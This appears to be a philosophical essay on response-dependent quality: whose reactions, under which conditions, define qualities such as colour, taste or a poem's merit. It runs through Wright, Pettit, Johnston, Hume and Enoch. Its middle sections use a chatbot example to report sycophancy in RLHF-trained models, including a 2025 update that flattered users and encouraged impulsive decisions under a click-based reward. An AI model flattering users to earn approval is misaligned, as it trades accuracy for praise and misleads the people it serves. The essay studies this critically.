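# Normal Conditions and Ideal Judges: Whose Reactions Define Quality

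## What does it mean for quality to consist in people's reactions?

A table top is square whether or not anyone is in the room, but some qualities seem to depend on people. It is hard to see what could make a soup delicious if nobody could ever enjoy it, or a poem moving if no possible reader would be moved by it. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent, meaning that a thing has them because it produces, or would produce, a certain reaction in certain people under certain conditions. The philosopher Mark Johnston coined the term in 1989, but the idea is much older. In the seventeenth century John Locke separated "primary" qualities such as shape and motion from "secondary" ones such as colour, taste and smell, which he took to be powers in objects to cause sensations in us.

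Modern accounts share a common form:

> x has quality Q if and only if x would produce reaction R in responders S under conditions C.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives nearly this formula, calling the responders "beings of sort B". The formula concerns how they *would* respond, so a pebble on the sea floor can be red though no one has seen it, and a dish can be delicious before anyone tastes it, much as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

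| Quality Q | Reaction R | Responders S | Conditions C |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | it looks red to them | people with ordinary colour vision | in full view, nearby, in daylight |
| delicious | they enjoy eating it | people used to this kind of food? | hungry but not starving, no head cold |
| moving | they feel moved | readers who know the language, and what else? | an attentive, unhurried reading? |

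Even for red, an easy case, normal conditions take some work to specify. According to the philosopher Crispin Wright's account, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, the surface must be fairly still, not too far away, and in good light, like that found outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object is in question, look at it attentively, have normal eyesight and a clear head, and possess the concept of the colour. With "delicious", it is already unclear whether a small child counts as a normal observer, or a visitor who grew up on another cuisine. "Moving" is harder still. If someone who buried her father last month weeps at an elegy, her grief might be distorting her reaction, or it might help her see what other readers have missed.

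### Approval as evidence and approval as the thing itself

On a response-dependent view, a meal that a diner enjoys is good because it pleases people like him. Their enjoyment constitutes the meal's quality, rather than being evidence of a further property, deliciousness, that the meal would have however people reacted to it. An engineer's approval of a bridge design, by contrast, is evidence that the bridge will hold. Whether it holds depends on the steel and the load, so her approval can be wrong if she took a bribe or misread a figure.

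The schema alone cannot separate the two cases. If engineers were infallible, a design would be sound if and only if they passed it, but they would still only be detecting soundness. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, makes the same point with shape and colour. In normal conditions, square things look square to normal people and red things look red. Their judgements about squareness reflect a fact that was already settled, while those about redness can be thought of as settling whether the thing is red.

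Plato first raised the question in his *Euthyphro* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), where Socrates asks Euthyphro what holiness is. Euthyphro eventually answers that the holy is whatever all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. He points out that a thing is carried because somebody carries it, and likewise a thing is loved because somebody loves it. But Euthyphro has also agreed that the gods love the holy *because* it is holy. Their love therefore explains why a thing is god-loved but not why it is holy, so being holy and being loved by the gods cannot be the same. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has described something that happens to the holy without saying what holiness is.

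In effect, Socrates treats the gods as perfect detectors of a piety that is there whether or not they love it. To hold instead that their love makes acts pious, Euthyphro would have had to reject the claim that the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. Wright calls this issue the "order of determination", meaning which side of "an act is pious if and only if the gods love it" explains the other.

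Even where reactions constitute a quality, one diner's reaction on one evening is only evidence of it. The schema concerns how responders S *would* react under conditions C, and that diner may not belong to S, or may have a cold and so not meet C. So people can be mistaken about quality even on a response-dependent view. The range of possible mistakes depends on how one specifies S and C.

### Why the responders and conditions carry the weight

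Two people can agree that "delicious" means "gives pleasure when eaten" and still disagree about nearly every dish, because one is thinking of the regulars at a roadside café and the other of trained tasters with rinsed mouths. They agree on the quality (Q) and the response (R), but not on whose responses count (S) or under what conditions (C).

Yates discusses a thought experiment in which surgeons swap everyone's red and green sensations overnight. If S means whoever is alive at the time, then tomorrow the grass is red, though nothing about the grass has changed. If S means people as they actually are today, the grass stays green and merely looks red. Many philosophers find the first description absurd. Yates doesn't find it absurd for colours, but he is less sure about moral value, where the parallel case is one in which everybody comes to approve of cruelty to animals. Simon Blackburn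 says that in that case people would have deteriorated and cruelty would be as bad as before. Similarly, if a restaurant chain slowly reshapes a town's tastes, we can say either that its burgers have become delicious or that the town's taste has got worse, depending on how we define S.

On the side of conditions, the most useful distinction comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, divides the influences that give people reason to discount a reaction into perturbing and limiting ones. A perturbing factor distorts the reaction, as coloured glasses distort how a wall looks, or as partiality distorts a father's view of his daughter's violin playing. A limiting factor is a lack of information, access or ability that keeps a person from reacting to what is there: the listener at the back of the hall, the reader who misses every allusion. Normal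 conditions are free of perturbing factors. Ideal conditions are free of limiting factors as well. (Pettit has a theory of how people can identify such factors without first knowing the right answer, which is a problem of its own.)

Normal conditions differ from ideal ones partly in how easily people can get into them. Jaffro (2015) observes in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* that a normal situation has to be one that many people can get into without special qualifications. Anyone can carry a jumper to the window to check its colour, but perhaps nobody has ever been in ideal conditions for judging a novel.

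Four standards come out of these choices, and they differ in how far they move from the people who actually use the thing.

Under the **actual-user standard**, users' actual reactions determine the quality. Jaffro's simplest formula for colour, that "blue" applies to things that look blue to perceivers, takes this form. The standard fits some qualities well. For example, a coat is fashionable if enough people now treat it as fashionable. The standard's drawback is that users as a group can never be wrong about the quality.

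The **normal-conditions standard** appeals to the reactions ordinary people have when nothing distorts them. Jaffro's second formula adds the phrase "in normal conditions", which lets us say that a blue thing merely looked grey at dusk. The phrase does not address the reactions of someone who saw clearly but understood little.

The **informed-responder standard** also uses the users' reactions, but the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and had reflected. The **ideal-observer standard** replaces the users with an imagined judge who has no relevant defects, a figure that Roderick Firth brought into modern moral philosophy in 1952. There is no sharp line between the two standards. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), analyses the right act as what people would want done if they were fully rational, and Jaffro places that closer to ideal conditions than to normal ones.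 Idealisation means replacing a real responder with an improved one when defining a quality, and each step makes the verdict harder to observe. A company can count its users' thumbs-up clicks, but it has to infer what they would have clicked after a week's reflection.

### One poem, five readings

A user asks a chatbot for a short poem about a goldfish. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, prints two poems that a chatbot wrote for a similar request, one of which had to begin every sentence with the letter g. Lambert mentions in passing that the poem written without this rule is of lower quality, but doesn't say whose judgment this is.

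The user's reaction to a poem can change even when its words stay the same. When she reads it sober, at a desk, she thinks it pleasant enough. After two drinks, she finds it lovely. If the chatbot delivers it with a compliment on her imagination, she warms to it. If someone has put a famous poet's name at the top, she reads slowly and finds depth in it. If a note explains its metre, she hears for the first time how the rhythm circles like the fish.

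Under the actual-user standard, all five readings count towards how good the poem is, since a user in fact had each reaction. A defender of normal conditions will want to exclude the reading after drinks, though many songs were written for people who have been drinking. The compliment looks like a perturbing factor because it is about the reader rather than the poem, but a good mood may also make a reader more generous and attentive. The famous name and the note on metre both change what the reader believes before she starts. The note is true and seems to remove a limiting factor, while the false name seems to add a distortion, though it too got her to read slowly. If the note counts because it informs her, it is unclear why the sober reading at the desk, without the note, should remain the baseline.

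### Training on reactions

Developers train chatbots partly on reactions of this sort, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first build a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human judgements, usually about which of two answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards high-scoring answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference and that the rating task captures it.

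A reward signal is any score that plays this part in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company considers when choosing its signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Some signals are checks like the bridge inspector's. In mathematics, a developer can reward the right answer whatever anyone thinks of it, and modern training does a good deal of this alongside RLHF. A goldfish poem has no such check, unless the user has asked for something checkable, such as sentences that begin with g. Lambert calls the RLHF reward at best a proxy for what developers want.

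Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition has been the tendency to favor answers that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) add that agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, and they call agreement sycophantic only when the situation called for correction or resistance. The compliment that came with the poem is what *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) calls praise, which concerns how highly the model rates the user or their work. The paper separates this from agreement, which is adopting the user's position.

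All of these definitions need some standard besides the user's pleasure. If the user has a date wrong, the standard is the calendar, but in matters of taste and personal life it is much less clear what the standard is. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance. Sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. There is little to check an answer against on those two subjects, which may explain the higher rates, though the percentages alone are not enough to show this.

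OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company thinks a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, probably amplified this behaviour. In trials before the release, a small group of users seemed to like the model, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose whose reactions to follow, and it went with the users. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release and called the launch the wrong decision.

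Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human judgements and found that the preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable than the rejected ones, and that ties were the most common result, so we can't conclude that human raters simply reward flattery. They argue that the preference recorded in such data depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what kind of judgement they are told to make. Lambert reports a question inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman that is still open in practice: whether the person who writes a request should also rate the answers, since someone else might be harder to flatter.

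## How can normal conditions be defined without circularity?

Whoever rates the goldfish poem, someone has to decide which of the five readings to set aside. The obvious policy is to keep those made in normal conditions, but defining normal conditions as those without perturbing factors is circular. A perturbing factor is one that distorts reactions, and a distorted reaction is one that misses the quality the thing really has. On a response-dependent view, that quality depends on how people react in normal conditions. So we can't use this definition to decide whether to throw out the reading made after two drinks.

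Some circular definitions are harmless. "A thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light" uses "red" to define red, but Yates points out that such a formula can still show a connection between ideas without reducing one to the other. A definition of "delicious" can avoid this repetition by describing the reaction as enjoyment instead of as the judgement that the soup is delicious. The circle is harmful if we have to know which soups are delicious before we can tell which conditions are normal, because then people's reactions in normal conditions can't be what makes soups delicious.

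### Three quick answers

Defining normal conditions as whatever conditions people need in order to judge correctly gives a claim that is true only because it is empty. Yates shows that we can equally say a thing is square if and only if it would look square, in conditions conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight. Anyone can accept that without examining a square, and it does not show that squareness depends on how things look. In *The Idea of a Normative Reason*, Lillehammer argues that if the favourable circumstances for detecting something are simply those in which people detect it, then everything is response-dependent and the term no longer distinguishes anything.

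Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, rules out "whatever it takes" wording in the formula's descriptions of the responders, the response and the conditions. A phrase like "the subjects who detect redness, whoever they are" doesn't specify anyone, since a person could write it without knowing who those subjects are. "A dish is good if people with good palates enjoy it" has nearly the same problem when the only way to identify people with good palates is to see which dishes they enjoy.

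A fixed list of conditions gives the definition content, but it doesn't allow for the discovery of new sources of error. Suppose that someone in 1900 had defined normal conditions for seeing colour as those without tinted glass, gaslight or fever. Sodium street lamps arrived in the 1930s, and a red car looks a muddy brown under them. Since the list doesn't exclude sodium light, the definition implies that the car really is brown at night. We would rather say that people had discovered a new way of being misled about colour. They should add sodium light to the list, but they need some standard other than the list to decide that it belongs there.

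The remaining answer defines normal conditions statistically, as the usual ones. But usual conditions are good for judging only by accident. People drink most wine with food, while talking and paying it little attention, and they read many novels half asleep. In a town of night-shift workers, people might see cars mostly under sodium lamps that make them look brown, but this would not make the cars brown.

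### Noon on a cloudy summer's day

Crispin Wright nevertheless relies on statistics in his account of colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he specifies statistically normal conditions rather than ideal ones because he thinks "ideal" would turn out to mean whatever conditions make colour judgements reliable. His chosen moment is noon on a cloudy summer's day. Statistics can establish what the light is like then, but they can't explain why he picks that hour, since cloudy summer noons make up a tiny share of the time people spend looking at things. The choice seems to come from the ordinary practice of treating such light as the best for seeing colours.

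Wright then puts his equation linking colour to judgement through four tests:

- Anyone who has the concept must be able to know that the equation is true just by reflecting on it (philosophers call this knowing it *a priori*).
- The conditions must be substantial, so no "whatever it takes".
- They must be independent, in that they presuppose no fact about the colour of the thing in question.
- Nothing must explain the match between judgement and colour better than the idea that judgement settles colour.

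The last test is there because of cases like pain. A person who understands what pain is will be in pain if and only if she judges that she is, but this may be only because nobody can be mistaken about her own pain, not because her judgement creates it.

Wright thinks colour passes all four tests. We can describe the light, the distance and the observer's eyesight without mentioning the colour of the thing she is looking at. Shape does not pass. An observer has to walk round an object to judge whether it is pear-shaped, and the object must not change shape while she walks. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of course notes, explains that this requirement seems to assume there is already a fact about what the shape is. Wright considers stationing several observers around the object at once, so that it would not need to keep its shape over time. Shape then fails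 because people also measure things, and measurements override judgements made by eye. People learned from experience that things which look square usually measure square.

Conditions for judging qualities like "moving" or "well written" have trouble passing the independence test. Wright's example is the moral judgement that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. His conditions require the judge to know the motives and foreseeable consequences, make no factual or logical mistakes, attend fully, and be a morally suitable person. The last requirement presupposes some of the moral facts that the judgement was meant to settle. Specifying "a reader of good taste" likewise presupposes some of the facts about which poems are good, and some ideal observer theories face the same difficulty. We could instead specify a reader who knows the language, has slept well and has read the poem twice.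 Those conditions are independent of the poem's quality, but nobody could know just by reflecting on the word "moving" that such a reader will judge the poem correctly. Tightening the conditions to pass one of Wright's tests tends to make them fail another.

There is also some doubt about whether normal conditions for seeing colour can be defined without circularity. Johnston imagines a ray that comes from the centre of green objects and acts directly on the visual cortex, so that they look red to everyone in every viewing situation. An attentive, clear-headed observer with healthy eyes who examines a green object at noon on a cloudy day appears to meet every condition on Wright's list, yet she judges it red. Johnston denies that this makes it red. Wright could say that a brain under the influence of the ray isn't "normal visual equipment", but if he redefines the phrase to exclude each new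 interference, it will come to mean whatever equipment gets colours right.

Wright faces a similar problem with intentions, and his solution is worth borrowing. What a person sincerely thinks she intends usually settles what she does intend, unless she is deceiving herself. People can deceive themselves in endless ways, so the condition "she is not deceiving herself" amounts to "nothing is making her wrong". Wright replaces the condition with a presumption that people aren't deceiving themselves until their actions clash with what they say. The drawback is that the equation is now only reasonable to believe, whereas before it was supposed to be true a priori. Applied to food, this would mean that a diner's pleasure counts until there is evidence against it. We wouldn't have to list every possible distortion in advance, but we would still have to say what that evidence would look like.

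### The shy chameleon

Even a perfect description of the right conditions runs into trouble if creating those conditions changes the thing. Johnston describes a shy and intuitive chameleon that is green in the dark. It senses when someone is about to look at it and instantly blushes bright red. Now take the natural way of writing the equation:

> x is green if and only if (if conditions are right, an observer judges that x is green).

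For the chameleon in the dark, the part in brackets is false. If conditions were right, the animal would be red and the observer would say so. The equation therefore wrongly implies that the chameleon isn't green in the dark, and the matching equation for red wrongly implies that it is already red.

There are real cases of this. Johnston points out that rhodopsin, the light-sensitive chemical in the rods of the eye, is crimson until enough light strikes it, then bleaches to yellow and finally turns transparent. People know its colour in near-darkness only because they can just about see it in light too weak to bleach it. Similarly, restaurant cooks who recognise a critic send out a better plate, so the presence of a qualified judge alters the dish.

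Wright's repair is to move the conditions to the front:

> If conditions are right, then (x is green if and only if an observer judges that x is green).

With the lights on, the chameleon is red and the observer judges it red, so the equation holds. In the dark, the equation doesn't settle the chameleon's colour. This is a bigger loss than it seems, because part of the original formula's appeal was that it covered things nobody was looking at, like the pebble on the sea floor. In the restaurant, the repaired equation lets the critic's reaction settle the quality of the critic's meal, but not of anyone else's. The repair also fails for a creature that changes colour only after someone has judged it, because the conditions were right when the judgement was made, but the judgement is now out of date.

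Johnston prefers to drop the "if … then" statement and talk about dispositions instead. A glass cup guarded by an angel who makes it shatterproof whenever something is about to hit it would not break if struck. It is still fragile, because its internal structure would make it break if the angel did not intervene. In the same sense, the chameleon's skin in the dark is disposed to look green, and only the animal's shyness prevents this from showing. Johnston calls this kind of interference altering and distinguishes it from masking, as when packing inside a fragile cup holds it together under a blow. On his view, the ordinary diner's plate has whatever quality the critic would have found in it if the kitchen had not known who was at the table, which is the quality critics try to discover by booking under false names.

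### Pettit begins with disagreement

Philip Pettit works in the opposite direction from Wright. He starts with how people learn and correct their use of words, and derives normal conditions from that. As Yates summarises it, people learn "red" from examples, such as a tomato and a post box, then apply the word to other things that strike them the same way. When their judgements clash, they hold back, and they rule out as abnormal any circumstance that reliably accompanies clashes of that kind. Normal conditions are the ones "fit to survive practices of resolving discrepancies". Pettit's 1999 paper *A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions* gives a more exact criterion: a factor is unfavourable if discounting the reactions it influences would help to maximise expected agreement in the long run. He calls the approach "ethocentric" because it rests on people's habits and practices.

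Two neighbours disagree about the colour of a parked car. Rosa, who saw it under a street lamp at eleven at night, says it is brown. Martin, who saw it at lunchtime, says it is red. They learned their colour words from the same sorts of examples, so neither can overrule the other. They suspend judgement and look for some difference between them. It might be Rosa's eyes, but when she looks again at noon she calls the car red, and when Martin looks at night he calls it brown. The disagreement therefore depends on the lighting, not the person. A green van also looks brownish under the lamp, because sodium lamps emit almost nothing but a narrow band of yellow light. If people discount colour judgements made under such lamps, a whole class of disputes disappears, so the neighbours can count the lamp as an unfavourable factor without knowing the car's real colour.

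The account avoids the faults of the three quick answers. Anyone can observe agreement without already knowing which things are red, so the definition isn't empty. It can accommodate sodium lamps and any later kind of lamp, because people can detect a new distorting factor by the disputes it causes. The link with correctness is not accidental if the word "red" refers to whatever property this practice of correction leads people to. Pettit insists, in a passage the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that the equation belongs to theorists and that ordinary speakers may have no notion of normal conditions. A child who carries a jumper to the window to check its colour is following the practice without having heard of the theory. According to Yates, Jussi Haukioja has argued that Pettit's is the only theory of normal conditions on which such equations can be known a priori.

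Still, agreement alone does not explain why Rosa and Martin should discount the sodium lamp and keep the daylight. If everyone judged colours only by sodium light, they would agree almost perfectly, because nearly everything would look some shade of yellowish brown. Pettit therefore also has to rely on the examples that people started from. A tomato and a lettuce look much alike under the lamp, so people who relied on it could no longer use colour words as they had learned them. People also judge colours much the same way in daylight as they do in shade, by a window and under most household bulbs, so anyone who discounted daylight would have to discount all of those too.

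Lillehammer presses a dilemma. Any response-dependent account has to treat some reactions as privileged. If further reactions privilege them, the same question arises about those, and the result is either a regress or a set of reactions privileged only by itself. If something else privileges them, the account rests on a standard that doesn't depend on reactions. Lillehammer is writing about reasons for action and allows that the dilemma may not apply to colour, since there might be unproblematic practical criteria for choosing which reactions count. Long-run agreement looks like such a criterion, because people use colour words mainly to pick out the same objects, and for that they need to agree. It is much less certain that people talk about poems in order to agree about them.

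Frank Jackson and Pettit accept that observers might not converge on any property, even in conditions that count as favourable. Fresh coriander, for example, tastes of soap to some people however clean their palates are. One option, which Johnston allows for colour, is to treat a quality as relative to a kind of perceiver and a kind of condition, so that coriander is delicious for some people and soapy for others.

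Yates notes that Pettit's theory concerns how a word comes to pick out a property, and leaves open whether that property is a power to cause reactions or a physical feature that the reactions detect. Discounting some reactions doesn't settle this, because engineers who disagree about whether a beam is straight also withhold judgement, compare viewpoints and discount the view through warped glass. We can therefore use Pettit's theory to decide which reactions to discount, but not whether a meal is more like a colour or more like a bridge.

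### An influence that moves everyone

Pettit's method starts when people disagree. Suppose a chatbot compliments every user on her imagination before showing her a poem, and this makes all of them like their poems more. They all find their poems lovely, so no disagreement leads anyone to look for a factor to blame. On a strict reading of the account, flattery would then be one of the normal conditions for reading a chatbot's poems. Johnston's ray has the same structure, since it affects everybody all the time. He devised it to test theories that treat colours as dispositions and does not discuss Pettit there, so the objection that follows applies his example to a different theory.

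Pettit has a good reply to the mild version. The account allows a person to disagree with her own earlier judgement. The user may find the poem in a drawer a month later, read it without the compliment, and think it thin. She can then suspend judgement and look for the difference, as Rosa and Martin did, and the compliment is an obvious candidate. Most flattery is intermittent enough for this to work, because people encounter the same text or soup on more than one occasion and in more than one mood.

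If the compliment came with every reading, she would have no such occasion. Pettit could then count the disagreements that *would* arise if someone took the flattery away, whether or not anybody ever does. His account would then cover the ray and the compliment again, but it would also cover many other factors. Dinner is less enjoyable without hunger, and most poems are less enjoyable without schooling. These comparisons show that a factor affects the reaction, but not which of the two reactions to keep. In the colour case the shared examples helped to decide, but a user who had only ever read poems while being complimented would have learned what "lovely" means from flattered readings.

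The aim of agreement might even favour flattery. Suppose unflattered readers split evenly over the goldfish poem while flattered readers all adore it. To maximise agreement, we would discount the unflattered reactions. Pettit's criterion concerns the long run, and he could argue that this consensus won't last once people notice how it came about. He could also compare the compliment to the sodium lamp. If flattery makes every poem seem lovely, readers can no longer use the word to tell poems apart. But I think this second reply wouldn't work for an influence that made only some poems seem better, such as a famous name at the top, since readers could still make fine distinctions between poems but base them on the name.

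In a different defence, reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright ties the standard to observers and conditions as they *actually* are, so grass stays green after the surgeons' overnight swap. This would also rule out the influence of a flattering chatbot that arrived tomorrow, but not an influence that was already widespread when the standard was fixed. It also ties quality to present tastes, which Peter Railton thinks is a mistake for moral value. In an example that Yates retells, people of the future reproduce by cloning and no longer attach moral importance to kinship. If our reactions set the standard, we have to say that these people have become insensitive to the value of kinship, not that its value has changed.

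Johnston relies on causes rather than disagreement. He says that the green object is not disposed to look red, because something extrinsic to its surface causes it to look red. He calls this mimicking, and compares it to a gold chalice that isn't fragile even though an angry angel shatters it whenever someone drops it. By this test, a compliment that arrives with a poem does not make the poem lovely, even if every reader receives one. But Johnston's definition applies only to causes that are extrinsic both to the thing and to the circumstances of viewing. Otherwise daylight, which is extrinsic to a red car and helps it look red, would count as mimicking. So before we can dismiss the compliment as mimicry, we need to know that it isn't part of the proper circumstances for reading the poem, as daylight is for seeing the car. A chatbot could also put the compliment into the poem itself, as birthday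 poems do, by having the goldfish admire the user's imagination, and then the compliment would no longer be extrinsic to the poem.

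## Why defer to ideal judges rather than ordinary ones?

If the goldfish in the poem admires the user's imagination, changing the conditions in which she reads the poem won't remove the flattery. A different reader, who has read hundreds of poems and isn't the one being praised, may be better able to tell whether the compliment is charming or the user just likes hearing it. Many philosophers therefore let the reactions of an improved judge settle how good a thing is, though they disagree about which improvements the judge needs. It is also unclear why judges should need improving at all if quality is defined by people's reactions.

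### Hume's critics

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), holds two views that seem to conflict. He thinks that beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates a thing. He also thinks that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would be as wrong as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. His solution is to let feelings decide, but to discount the feelings of people who are in no state to judge. A man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate, and Hume believes that most people have some milder defect when they judge art. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of the few critics who have five traits:

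| Trait | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|
| Delicacy | people who notice only the coarse and obvious qualities of a work |
| Practice | people whose impressions are still confused and hesitant |
| Comparison | people who admire trivial beauties because they have met nothing better |
| Freedom from prejudice | the author's friends and rivals, and people who can't see past the habits of their own time |
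| Good sense | people who can't follow how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose |

In Pettit's terms, prejudice is a perturbing factor and the other four defects are limiting ones. Hume's unprejudiced critic still reads from a point of view, that of the work's intended audience. An orator has to win over a particular audience, so a foreigner who reads the speech centuries later must put himself in that audience's place. By the same rule, a critic should read the goldfish poem, including its compliment, as its addressee would, and then judge whether the compliment suits a poem of that kind.

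Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Sancho Panza boasts that judgement in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once tasted a cask of wine that was supposed to be excellent. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other called it good apart from a taste of iron. People laughed at both until someone emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong.

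The key proves that the kinsmen detected something in the wine, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse, which they took for granted. Each also missed what the other tasted, which may be a good reason to ask for a joint verdict. The people who laughed presumably liked the wine without reservation, and it is hard to say what they lost by not tasting the key.

### Firth's observer and Lewis's imagination

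Hume's critics are rare human beings, but no real person could match the ideal observer in Roderick Firth's 1952 article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. For Firth, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once, which excludes someone who knows about a famine without imagining it. Firth leaves out moral facts to keep the definition from being circular. The observer also has no interests or emotions directed at particular people, which excludes the father at his daughter's violin recital. It reacts in the same way to acts that are alike, and in other respects it is a normal human being.

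David Lewis asked for much less in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Valuing a thing, for Lewis, means wanting to want it, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it. Imaginative acquaintance means picturing accurately what the thing would be like. A person who wonders whether a solitary life is good has to imagine living one. Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis doesn't require impartiality either, and by "we" he means the speaker and people like the speaker. His view is therefore closer to the informed-responder standard than to Firth's.

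### How to recognise a good critic

Hume asks where to find such critics and how to tell them from pretenders. He answers that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about like any others. The usual objection is that this repeats the "good palates" circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, good works are those that good critics approve, and good critics, those with the five traits, turn out to be the people who approve good works.

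Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, shows that most of the traits avoid the charge of circularity. We can test whether a critic reasons well, or find out whether he is related to the poet, without judging the poem. Practice and comparison only require a critic to have read many different poems, including bad ones. Delicacy is harder, because Hume describes it as a quick perception of beauty and deformity, and we seem to need to know what is beautiful before we can tell who perceives it. Kivy suggested looking for people who are emotionally sensitive in general. But Hume recommends cultivating taste as a remedy for people who feel the events of life too keenly, and Windsor infers that such people don't already have taste.

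Other defenders of Hume have tried to keep his standard despite the circle. Jeffrey Wieand observes that the circle affects only how we find the critics, whose verdicts could make things beautiful even if nobody knew who they were. He is right, but such a standard would be useless, and we would have no reason to believe in it. James Noxon accepts the circle as a description of what happens historically. Great works survive because connoisseurs look after them, and connoisseurs earn the name by appreciating great works. But any clique that admired its own favourites could give the same account of itself.

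Windsor's own solution is the test of time. Hume says that Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later. From works that last like this, people can derive rough rules about what pleases and use them to check a critic's delicacy. Windsor imagines two visitors in front of Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. One points out that the disciple's far hand is too large for its distance from the viewer. The other agrees that this is a flaw and that he had missed it, so he has some evidence that his companion's taste is finer. The rule about proportion supports the first visitor's judgment, as the key in the cask supported the wine tasters' in Hume's story.

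This removes the logical circle, but the test of time is imperfect. Windsor admits that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth. The test also has to be independent of critics. Windsor thinks it is, because masterpieces please everyone, not just connoisseurs, but most people who admire Homer met his work through teachers and publishers who had already learned to admire him. For a poem that a chatbot wrote this morning, the test can help only indirectly, through rules drawn from older poems. If the test does work, ordinary audiences certify the ideal judges over a long enough period.

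Hume's traits may also have the same problem as Wright's "morally suitable" judge, because some of them may not be plain facts about a person. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, accepts that training by itself causes no problem. It may take practice to notice that cola from a can tastes more metallic than cola from a bottle, but "metallic" is still a description. "Good sense" and "delicacy", however, are partly terms of praise. If the theory needs them, it amounts to the claim that a dish is delicious when enjoying it would be *fitting*, without saying what makes enjoyment fitting. Nick Zangwill also asks how we know that these are good traits for a critic without already knowing what good judgement is. Hume appeals to universal agreement, but Windsor finds plausible exceptions, such as the art critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for judging paintings without the repeated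 viewing that Hume recommends.

### Why repair the watch?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that reactions create value should defer to ideal critics, even if we can find them. In his example, which Sobel quotes, replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could never be slow, and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, improving a judge makes sense if the judge is detecting something. But if enjoyment makes food delicious, it is unclear why a trained diner's enjoyment should do so any better than an untrained diner's.

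One answer Enoch considers is that theories with ideal judges give more plausible results. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that people could tailor any number of theories to give the right results, so a theory needs some other reason in its favour. Lewis answered that people already idealise, since we try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch thinks we do this because we assume, rightly or wrongly, that there is a fact to discover that is independent of our reactions. He allows that a theorist who openly sets out to revise this assumption is in a stronger position.

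Another reason to idealise is that it allows for mistaken reactions. According to *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, a person whose moral attitudes could never be wrong would have nothing left to learn. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, also treats the gap between appearance and reality as the main justification for idealising. The possibility of error is a reason to discount some reactions, but it doesn't determine which ones, and the normal-conditions standard already allows for mistakes. Jurjako supports idealising by comparing reasons for action with colours. But his example of green uses an ordinary perceiver in normal light, so the comparison seems to favour normal conditions over ideal ones.

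Sobel has a better reply. Suppose a careful tester wants to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. She would have you rinse your mouth between samples, keep you about equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case you can still taste toothpaste during the first. She could also run the test double-blind. These precautions make sure that you react to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste. They don't steer you towards a flavour she already knows to be your favourite. There is an independent fact for her to get right, but it is about what each flavour is like for you to eat, and your reaction still settles which one is your favourite.

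Sobel applies this to desires in general. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. Her desire is for the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would get. So anyone who thinks desires matter already has a reason to give authority to desires based on an accurate picture. Sobel also doubts that idealisers are rigging their theories to get convenient answers, since a judge whose reactions nobody can observe would be a poor tool for that. He rejects Enoch's assumption that our good would be alien to us unless it depended on our actual desires. Visitors to a town who ask local people which restaurants are good don't feel that the answer imposes a stranger's taste on them.

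Enoch was not persuaded and restated his challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel does seem to have shown that there is a reason to idealise, but that reason supports only some of the improvements philosophers have proposed. It supports Lewis's imaginative acquaintance. It also supports the note about the goldfish poem's metre and Hume's advice to read a work more than once, since both help the reader react to the poem that is actually there.

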